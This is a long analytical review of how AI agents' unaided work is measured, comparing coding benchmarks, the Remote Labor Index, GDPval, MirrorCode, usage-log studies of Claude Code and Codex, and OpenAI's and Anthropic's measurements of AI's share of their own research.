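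METR also accepts that automatic scores are useful for comparing models, though the ranking can change when quality is also scored. In November, Claude Opus 5 scored highest on Senior SWE-Bench for correct behaviour but trailed both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the stricter measure.

### From a score to unaided completion

A benchmark score measures work done without intervention, since nobody helps the agent between the instruction and the patch. If the tests are sound and the agent hasn't seen the answers, the score estimates how often the agent's first patch behaves as required.

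Much of the human work comes before that attempt, however. People have already noticed the problem, described it and set up the software, and for SWE-bench Pro they have also spelled out the requirements. Snorkel AI cites a Pro instruction that runs to 5,888 characters and names about 32 pieces of code. One of Snorkel's own tasks, written like a message to a colleague, takes 549 characters and names none. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro measures how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves an ambiguous one.

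SWE-bench contains only issues whose fixes were tested and merged. It leaves out reports that maintainers rightly reject, like the supposed .NET bug that turned out to be deliberate behaviour, so an agent that would "fix" such reports loses no points.

A benchmark score also gives a one-line fix the same weight as an afternoon's work. OpenAI estimates that 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take a person less than 15 minutes and only 45 take more than an hour. An agent that failed only those 45 would score 91%. If the short tasks take 10 minutes on average, the middle group 30 minutes and the long ones two hours, the tasks it completed would account for 64% of the total working time.

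A score for passing tests also has to exclude the passing patches that nobody would merge. If an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues and, as in METR's 2026 study, about half of those patches are good enough to merge, it has completed about 30 issues unaided. It might finish most of the other 30 after a round of comments, as many human contributors do, but the comments would count as interventions.

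## Grading whole projects and professional deliverables

Few jobs outside programming come with a set of tests, so a whole advertisement, floor plan or insurance report needs a different completion criterion. On the Remote Labor Index, graders decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. On GDPval, experts compare the agent's work with a professional's. MirrorCode uses automatic tests but applies them to an entire program. In the first half of 2026, the best published scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 56% on MirrorCode and 74% on GDPval, although the models were released only months apart.

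### Acceptance by a client: the Remote Labor Index

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mainly from work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41. The final set has 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and the professional's finished deliverable. The professionals reported an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

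The agent gets the brief and the files, and nobody helps it. Three people then compare its deliverable with the professional's, and each gives one of three grades:

1. A reasonable client would reject the deliverable, because it meets the brief less well than the professional's or is of much lower quality.
2. The deliverable meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
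3. The deliverable earns a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3.

The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

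In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successes were mostly audio editing, images, written reports and web charts. The projects Manus completed were also cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so weighting by price cuts its score from 2.5% to 1.2%.

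The best rate had risen slowly to 4.2% by February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the Fable 5 figure as 16.1%, which was the number first published. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

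Part of the rise comes from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4% even though it already had a longer time limit and more software. Better models therefore probably account for much of the improvement, although Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

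The index behind the 15.8% leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which would probably be harder for an agent. It also leaves out back-end programming, which agents do comparatively well, because graders can't easily judge it in a web browser.

### Comparison with an expert: GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) by picking 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy and having experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list, following international health standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

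For the 220 public tasks, experts from the same occupation see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. They rank the deliverables and explain their choice. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The usual summary is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (comparisons the AI won + ties) ÷ all comparisons

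The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. Experts preferred its work on these tasks to the professionals' 60% of the time and rated the two equal 14% of the time. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 57% with the same share of ties.

The win-or-tie rate still doesn't show how often somebody could use the result without correcting it. A deliverable can win despite a mistake if the human version is worse, or lose even though it is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at GPT-5's losses, though nobody did the same for its wins. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In about 29% of cases, the experts judged the work unfit for use, including roughly 3% where they judged it catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult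 to a customer. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's version was better than the human one.

Presentation also matters. Better prompts, which mainly told GPT-5 to check for errors and ugly layouts, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how the experts are guided to judge work as a customer would and not by superficial features.

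Checking also takes time. A professional needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the public tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and Patwardhan and colleagues counted 39% of its attempts as good enough. If the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average comes to:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

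A model that works 90 times as fast as a person therefore saves only 11% of the person's time. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, and with the model's and reviewer's times unchanged, the average would be about 219 minutes, a saving of 46%. The calculation assumes that every win is ready to use and every loss is worthless. Both assumptions are doubtful, since the first tends to overstate the saving and the second to understate it.

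### Replacing the human judges

Several groups have tried to automate the experts' grading. OpenAI trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, differs more. It uses the public tasks, but an AI judge compares one model's deliverable with another's instead of with a human's. Each model gets an Elo score, a rating like those in chess, which rises when the judge prefers its work. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports 1,861 for Claude Opus 5 on the second version of the test, over 100 points ahead of Fable 5. These scores rank models but can't be converted into the share of tasks a model does as well as a professional.

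The Remote Labor Index is a harder case. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in the proper applications, and tuned it until it accepted about as many deliverables from older models as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and then made an attractive picture with an image generator. To notice the problem, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the model, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software.

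### Rebuilding a whole program: MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR use no judges in MirrorCode, which requires an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program any number of times, with any input, and see the output. It also gets the program's documentation and a set of example tests.

The 25 programs include file utilities, compression tools and programming language interpreters. Each has hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. For scoring, the new code runs on a separate system without the original program, so an agent can't cheat by writing code that forwards inputs to the original.

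METR announced the first results in April 2026, with a subtitle calling them evidence of AI doing "some weeks-long coding tasks" (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). The full benchmark followed in June. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

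In the best-known result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to do the same. On one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600.

These are the longest pieces of unaided work on any of the three tests, but they start from an unusually good specification. An agent can settle any question about what the new program should do by running the original, and few clients can supply a working copy of the product they want. The grading checks only the output, so a solution could pass even if no maintainer would merge its code. The original source code was probably also in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents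 rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of being memorised and failed on others that did show signs. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it may have helped.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard drops the small programs and allows ten times as many tokens per attempt as most runs in the original study had, so its scores are not comparable with the 56%.

### Why the scores differ so much

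| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | A client's brief and files | A detailed request, often with reference files | A working program, its documentation and example tests |
| What it delivers | Mostly images, video, 3D models and audio | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | A command-line program |
| Human time | 29 hours on average | 7 hours on average | 2–17 weeks for gotree (estimate) |
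| Rule for success | A client would accept it, and it is as good as a professional's | An expert ranks it level with a professional's or higher | Identical output on every test |
| Best score, February to June 2026 | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 56% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The gap exists even for a single model. GPT-5.2 had a win-or-tie rate of 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting, but Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists it at 2.5% or less.

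Longer projects are an obvious explanation, but not a good one. Rebuilding gotree would take a person far longer than the typical freelance project. Within the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as human time rises, and if anything it rises slightly. The Center for AI Safety therefore considers METR's time horizon unsuitable for this kind of work. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. (On GDPval, by contrast, models do best on tasks of under two hours and get steadily worse as tasks get longer.)

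The amount of guidance in the brief matters more. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their requests to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. MirrorCode leaves the agent almost nothing to guess. By contrast, one client on the Remote Labor Index wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voice-over, so the agent had to design every frame.

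A deliverable's file type determines whether an agent can check its own work. A MirrorCode agent can run the example tests at any time and see which ones fail. An agent that has made a video or a 3D model has to watch or inspect it, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to do this. This fits the evidence from Rahman and colleagues that failing tests help agents recover from mistakes.

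A strict grading rule lowers scores too, but it can't be the main reason, since MirrorCode has the strictest rule of the three and a score 13 times that of the Remote Labor Index. A MirrorCode solution fails if one character of its output is wrong, but the agent can find and fix the mistake if it occurs in an example test. A freelance project can fail because of one corrupt file or mismatched drawing that the agent may never notice. On GDPval, the agent loses a comparison over a serious flaw only if the expert finds it and thinks it outweighs whatever is wrong with the human version.

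### Nine requirements out of ten

In one Remote Labor Index project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Suppose a grader turns this brief into a checklist of ten items, worth one point each. The agent passes nine of them, including that the files open, all the rooms are there, the doors and windows are in the right places, and the labels are legible. It fails the tenth, which requires the dimensions to match the client's measurements, because it drew the bathroom 20 centimetres too wide.

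The deliverable scores 90% on the checklist, but the client rejects it because the furniture layouts and the pictures all depend on the wrong width, and a bath ordered from the plan might not fit. An agent that made one such mistake in every project would average 90% on the checklist and have an automation rate of zero.

The grader could require correct dimensions. That works for flaws somebody anticipated, but GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would have satisfied an item such as "includes a realistic picture". Mazeika and colleagues first tried checklists, but switched to a single overall judgement because deliverables could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

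Even a good checklist can make projects look closer to completion than they are. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten essential requirements, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only about 35% of projects.

### Partial credit

Partial credit can show progress that all-or-nothing grading hides. In October 2025 the six agents on the Remote Labor Index had completed between two and six projects each, too few to tell them apart reliably. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had graders compare the agents' deliverables and decide which were closer to completion. On the resulting Elo scale, Manus had 509 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, so Manus would win about 64% of direct comparisons. Newer models generally ranked higher, though nearly all of their work was still unacceptable. An automation rate near zero would have been little help in predicting the jump to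 15.8%.

The usual objection to partial credit is that a client can't use 90% of a product. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both partial-credit scores and full completion rates, which can differ widely. It covers 122 professional tasks, from routing a circuit board to calculating legal fees, and a program grades each result against a hidden reference. In November 2026 the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4% with partial credit but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. If the completed tasks earned full marks, the tasks it didn't complete averaged 58%. The lowest-ranked model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 26.5% with partial credit but completed only seven of the 122 tasks.

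The choice of grading rule can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 5.5 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra but earned less partial credit. On a programming benchmark in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* listings, one GPT-6 Astra run scores 16% under the strictest rule and 69% under the most lenient.

For an estimate of unaided completion, the reply is right, because averaging many unfinished deliverables doesn't produce a finished one. But a client's standard can be lower than perfection, as gotree shows. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one for a rarely used command that edits dates. The task remains unsolved by MirrorCode's own rule, but Epoch AI describes it as solved, with a footnote, and most biologists who use the toolkit would probably agree. They would disagree if the one failure corrupted their data. A good threshold therefore depends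 on which part is missing, which a percentage of tests or checklist items doesn't show.

Partial credit also doesn't reliably show how much work is left. An architect might correct one dimension in ten minutes, or might have to redraw the plan, the layouts and the pictures. The time a professional needs to bring a rejected deliverable up to standard would be a measure of both progress and usefulness. METR estimated this time for 15 coding runs in 2025, but the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and MirrorCode don't report it.

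## Usage logs: how people delegate to agents

Usage logs are records of real sessions with an AI product. They show what work people choose to delegate and how closely they supervise that work, whereas benchmarks and graded projects show how agents do on work that researchers have picked. Logs rarely come with a test or a grader, so whoever analyzes them has to infer from the transcript what the user wanted and whether they got it.

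### From a session to a statistic

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a spreadsheet export to a sales program. The agent works for three minutes and stops. The user asks for a different date format, the agent works for another 40 seconds, and the user closes the window. The log records two turns (a turn is one user message and the work that follows it), 3 minutes 40 seconds of agent work and no interruptions. It doesn't directly show whether the second message corrected a mistake or added a new request, how long a person would have taken to do the same work, or whether the export worked.

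Every sample leaves some people out. Anthropic let METR study about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, all from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The sampling unit matters too. To study agents that reach Claude through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, Anthropic sampled about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. An agent that takes 100 actions to do a job appears 100 times as often in such a sample as one that takes a single action.

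To protect privacy, researchers at the AI companies mostly don't read the sessions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the company's system, Anthropic Insights, in which Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it. The system tallies the answers, or groups similar ones into clusters that Claude describes, and drops any cluster that is too small. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) included a cluster of requests only if it had at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. Such minimums hide rare uses, which may include the most autonomous ones.

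The wording of the questions can also mislead. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a problem in every one. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Outside researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chats first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

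Automatic records provide a partial check on a classifier's labels. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels, but the changed code may not work, and no automatic record shows whose idea the change was. In the API study, manual checks found that Claude sometimes labelled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the study's estimate that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way is probably too high.

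### Length of uninterrupted work

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy timed each turn in Claude Code from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain the fall.

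The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as further support for its idea of a deployment overhang. This is weak evidence, because we would also expect a gradual rise if people took weeks to discover what each new model could do.

Run length has problems as a measure of autonomy besides its dependence on the model's speed. An agent may finish a job sooner by splitting it among several others, and it runs longer when it gets stuck. In 17% of interruptions, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

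### Why approval and interruption rise together

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can also let it act without asking. New users (those with fewer than 50 sessions) did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

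The two trends are compatible because approval and interruption are partly substitutes. Suppose the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A user who approves each action can refuse the edit, while one who has approved everything in advance has to notice the mistake and interrupt. So interruptions can become more frequent as users give the agent more freedom, and an agent that is rarely interrupted may have a user who checks every step.

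Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and they may not be typical users. Anthropic published the approval figures on February 18, 2026, and they cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who use an agent that often may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

API traffic shows a similar pattern. Claude estimated that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step would take too long.

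The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how often users correct Claude. In only 32% of interruptions did users supply missing technical context or correct Claude. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

Most corrections come after the agent has stopped. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, according to an AI classifier, they pushed back in a message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. An interruption count would miss about ten out of every eleven of these responses. (Developers who publish their logs may be unusually demanding.)

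Counting every later message as a correction would overstate how often users correct agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a whole task at the start and refined it as they went. In the spreadsheet example, the request for a new date format is an intervention if the agent ignored the original instructions, but arguably a new small job if the user had never mentioned dates. A count of unaided completions depends on a classifier correctly labeling thousands of such cases.

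The agent can also end its own turn by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches. These pauses shorten the run, but an agent that asks instead of guessing may need fewer corrections later.

### Who makes which decisions

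Anthropic's study of expertise covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

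This division helps explain how AI can write nearly all the code while people still direct the work. In the spreadsheet example, the user decided that the program needed an export and how the dates should look, and neither decision required the user to write code. The percentages are rough, though, because the classifier selects which decisions to list and counts a file name choice as much as any other execution decision.

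Claude took more actions between user messages when it did more of the planning. It took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

The classifier also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The scale measures knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts.

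Each message from a novice set off about five actions, and each message from an expert about twelve, or about 140% more. But experts bring different work, and after Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more.

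Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic called a success "verified" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation. By that standard, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28–33% of those rated intermediate or higher. When partial success also counted and no such evidence was required, the figures were 77% and 91–92%. The share of jobs actually finished probably lies in the very wide range between the strict and loose figures.

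The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because Claude inferred both from the same transcript. A user's instructions may look precise because the session went smoothly, and a user whom Claude keeps having to correct looks like a novice. The controls for type of work can't remove this problem. Success may also be easier to verify for some users than for others. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any occupation, and Anthropic suggests that they may just be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for.

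### The size of what people ask for

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini read users' requests and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each, counting only hands-on work. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

| Users who made at least one request that would take a person | December 2025 | May 2026 |
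|---|---|---|
| More than 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| More than 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These figures could rise even if people kept making the same kinds of requests, because a person who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one large one. If all users were alike and every request had the same chance of being large, users would have had to send 2.8 times as many requests to produce the increase in the first row, and about 14 times as many to produce the increase in the second. Heavier use could plausibly account for much of the first increase, but probably not all of the second.

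The time estimates are hard to check. Johnston and colleagues tried the same model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 between its estimates and the average time of the five fastest solvers. The problems are self-contained puzzles, so the result is little help in judging estimates for an eight-hour job in a large codebase. A correlation also can't detect a constant error, since estimates that were all double the true time would correlate just as well. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises in a footnote that the thresholds be treated as directional, not exact. In early evidence from more realistic work, METR found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

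Even perfect estimates would measure only what users asked for. A request for a complete application still counts as an eight-hour request if the user receives a broken prototype. The figures are therefore evidence of growing delegation, but they don't show how many of the large jobs Codex finished.

Users were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour's work in the first message of a session as in the fourth. They seem to hand over the largest piece first and then ask for smaller changes.

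OpenAI's own staff delegate far more than its customers. In one week in June 2026, 28.6% of the staff who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point, while about two thirds of outside users never had two running at once. The median staff user had agents running for 2.5 hours on June 11. The top 1% averaged about 71 hours a day or more, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. This total adds up overlapping runs and includes gaps of up to 30 minutes, so it doesn't mean 71 hours of steady output. OpenAI is also an unusual workplace because its staff can use its models without limits and have plenty of help using them.

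The study also counts tokens, which don't measure completed work. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Part of the increase comes from switching from a chatbot to an agent, so it doesn't mean that the legal department was doing 13 times as much work.

### Two hours, three and a half, or nineteen

In January 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index compared METR's time horizon with a similar measure based on usage logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take humans about 2 hours. In the logs, which came mostly from the same model, the success rate was 50% at about 3.5 hours for the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product.

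To get the last two figures, Appel and colleagues sampled a million API records and a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and judged whether it had succeeded. The team then sorted the records by task using O*NET, which lists the tasks in each occupation, and fitted a straight line to the average success rate and average length of each task. In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on those of five hours or more. On Claude.ai it fell much more slowly, and the 19-hour figure was extrapolated from the line.

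| | METR's tests | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success at | About 2 hours | About 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |
| Who chooses the tasks | METR | Customers | Users |
| What counts as an attempt | A whole run | One prompt and one response | A whole conversation |
| Human help during the attempt | None | None within the exchange | As much as the user gives |
| Who judges success | Mostly a program | Claude | Claude |
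| Who estimates human time | People who did the task, or an expert | Claude | Claude |

Anthropic (2026) gives two main reasons for the gap: users' choice of tasks and their ability to break work into steps. The first can have a large effect. Suppose there are 100 four-hour tasks and Claude can do 40 of them. If users who know its strengths bring it 50 tasks, including 35 of those 40, Claude succeeds on 70% of the tasks in the log but could do only 40% of the full set. Selection could also hide progress, because users may give a better model harder work, leaving the success rate unchanged.

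Splitting a job into turns lets users catch mistakes early. A person who wants a financial model can ask for the assumptions, check them, and only then ask for the calculations. That way an error in the assumptions doesn't ruin the whole job, and Claude doesn't have to do five hours' work in one attempt. The API records don't capture this process because each contains a single exchange, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. In those cases, Claude may be judging one step as if it were the whole job.

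Users also supply part of the work. Only 32% of Claude.ai conversations were "directive", compared with 64% of API records (in directive use, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth). Most of the successes behind the 19-hour figure were therefore probably joint efforts, and many would not count as unaided completions.

The fourth reason is that Claude judged whether tasks succeeded. The lines are so flat that a small error in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. If success on the API falls from 60% at half an hour to 50% at 3.5 hours, an overestimate of five percentage points is enough to explain the difference from METR, because the corrected line would cross 50% at 2 hours. The average Claude.ai conversation had a 67% success rate and a task length of 3.1 hours. A line from there to 50% at 19 hours drops about one point per hour, so each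 point of error moves the result by about an hour. Errors that large are plausible, given that METR's estimate for this model fell from 50 minutes to 8 when maintainers judged the work instead of automatic tests.

Mistakes in the time estimates may add to the effect. If Claude labels some two-hour tasks as ten-hour ones, the "ten-hour" group includes easier work than it should, which makes the success rate seem to fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

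The result also depends on how the records are grouped. Across all the API records, the average task length was 1.7 hours and the success rate was 49%. A straight line fitted to the individual records would pass through those averages, so if it slopes downwards, it must cross 50% before 1.7 hours. The published estimate of where success falls to 50% is 3.5 hours, twice as long, perhaps because the analysis gave common and uncommon tasks equal weight and left out the rarest.

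Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes, but together they are easily large enough that the logs aren't good evidence that METR's 2-hour figure was too low. Of the three figures, only METR's describes Claude working alone on a fixed set of tasks.

### What the logs leave out

A session log usually ends before anyone has used the result. Baumann and colleagues could follow the work a little further because their logs are linked to commits. They found that 59.4% of the code the agents wrote reached a commit, while users discarded most of the rest. (An earlier release of the data, with 6,000 sessions, had given 44%.)

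Even those logs don't record later changes to the code, so they miss work that a successful session can create for people. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that modified agents' code. It found no sign that this code needed more bug fixes than code written by people, so much of the work may have been ordinary maintenance.

Logs can also miss failed sessions. An AI judge gave the sessions in SWE-chat an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned without being captured, and each would have scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

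Usage logs don't include tasks that people never delegate. Stephen Toub's team at Microsoft kept Windows-specific code away from its agent, and the agent's session logs wouldn't show how much of that work there was. An office that delegates 50 of its 60 jobs and one that delegates 50 of 5,000 could produce identical logs. Researchers need a separate record of all the work to find the share that people delegate.

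Usage logs are hardest to interpret when the user says nothing, because a user who accepts a result without comment may have checked it carefully, glanced at it, or given up. Novices in the expertise study abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experienced users interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still watching. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, but it doesn't show that anyone was watching in the 91% of turns without an interruption, especially since people who run five agents at once can hardly follow them all.

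SWE-chat offers weak evidence that people check code less carefully when they leave the writing to an agent. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. The higher acceptance rate may not reflect better code, because an automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in the code from those agent-written sessions as in code people wrote themselves. The flaws may have other causes than careless checking, since the projects may have differed and people also miss flaws in code they have read. Logs would help settle this if they recorded whether users had opened the changes or run the program before accepting them.

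## How OpenAI and Anthropic measure AI's share of their research

AI companies can study their staff's work more closely than their customers' sessions, because they also have the experiments, messages and code that surround each session. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published measurements of how much of their research AI does. OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at the jobs researchers give them. Anthropic listed the kinds of work that go into building its models and graded how far Claude carries out each one.

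### Spending, runtime and experiments

OpenAI's figures come from two reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on September 6, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18. Most of the measures record how heavily researchers use agents or how busy they are:

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the tokens a median researcher uses per day | More than $600 in mid-August, $2,400 in October | Whether the work succeeded |
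| Agent runtime | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | What the agents did in that time |
| Code contributed | Rising during 2026 | Whether the code was useful |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August since tracking began in January 2025 | What the experiments showed |
| Tasks completed without intervention | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October | Work that researchers didn't delegate |

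The October spending figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which also puts the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day, up from just over $7,000 in mid-August. These figures use the list prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. OpenAI gives several possible reasons for the rise, including more activity, more expensive models and changes in how the models behave. A researcher who moves the same job to a model that costs twice as much per token doubles the figure without delegating any more work.

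The runtime figure uses eight-hour workdays, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, as if each researcher kept one agent running around the clock. Before June, agents' total runtime had been lower than the total time people worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that more runtime doesn't establish more research output. As in usage logs, slow or stuck agents also add hours, so the ratio doesn't show that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three extra colleagues.

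An experiment is closer to a unit of work than a token or an hour is. But the number of experiments depends on the available computing power, which OpenAI says has grown significantly since 2025, and researchers may choose experiments less carefully when they are easy to run. OpenAI also calls counts of lines of code "relatively easy to gather, but hard to interpret".

Some of the more persuasive evidence is indirect. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at the office hours several teams held to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Agents seem to be answering questions that colleagues used to answer, which a count of merged code would miss.

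In response to a hypothetical question in the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Researchers who say this clearly value the agents, but they didn't have to make the trade. METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of a different survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR also cited its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. That difficulty probably affects OpenAI's survey as well.

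### How often OpenAI's agents finish alone

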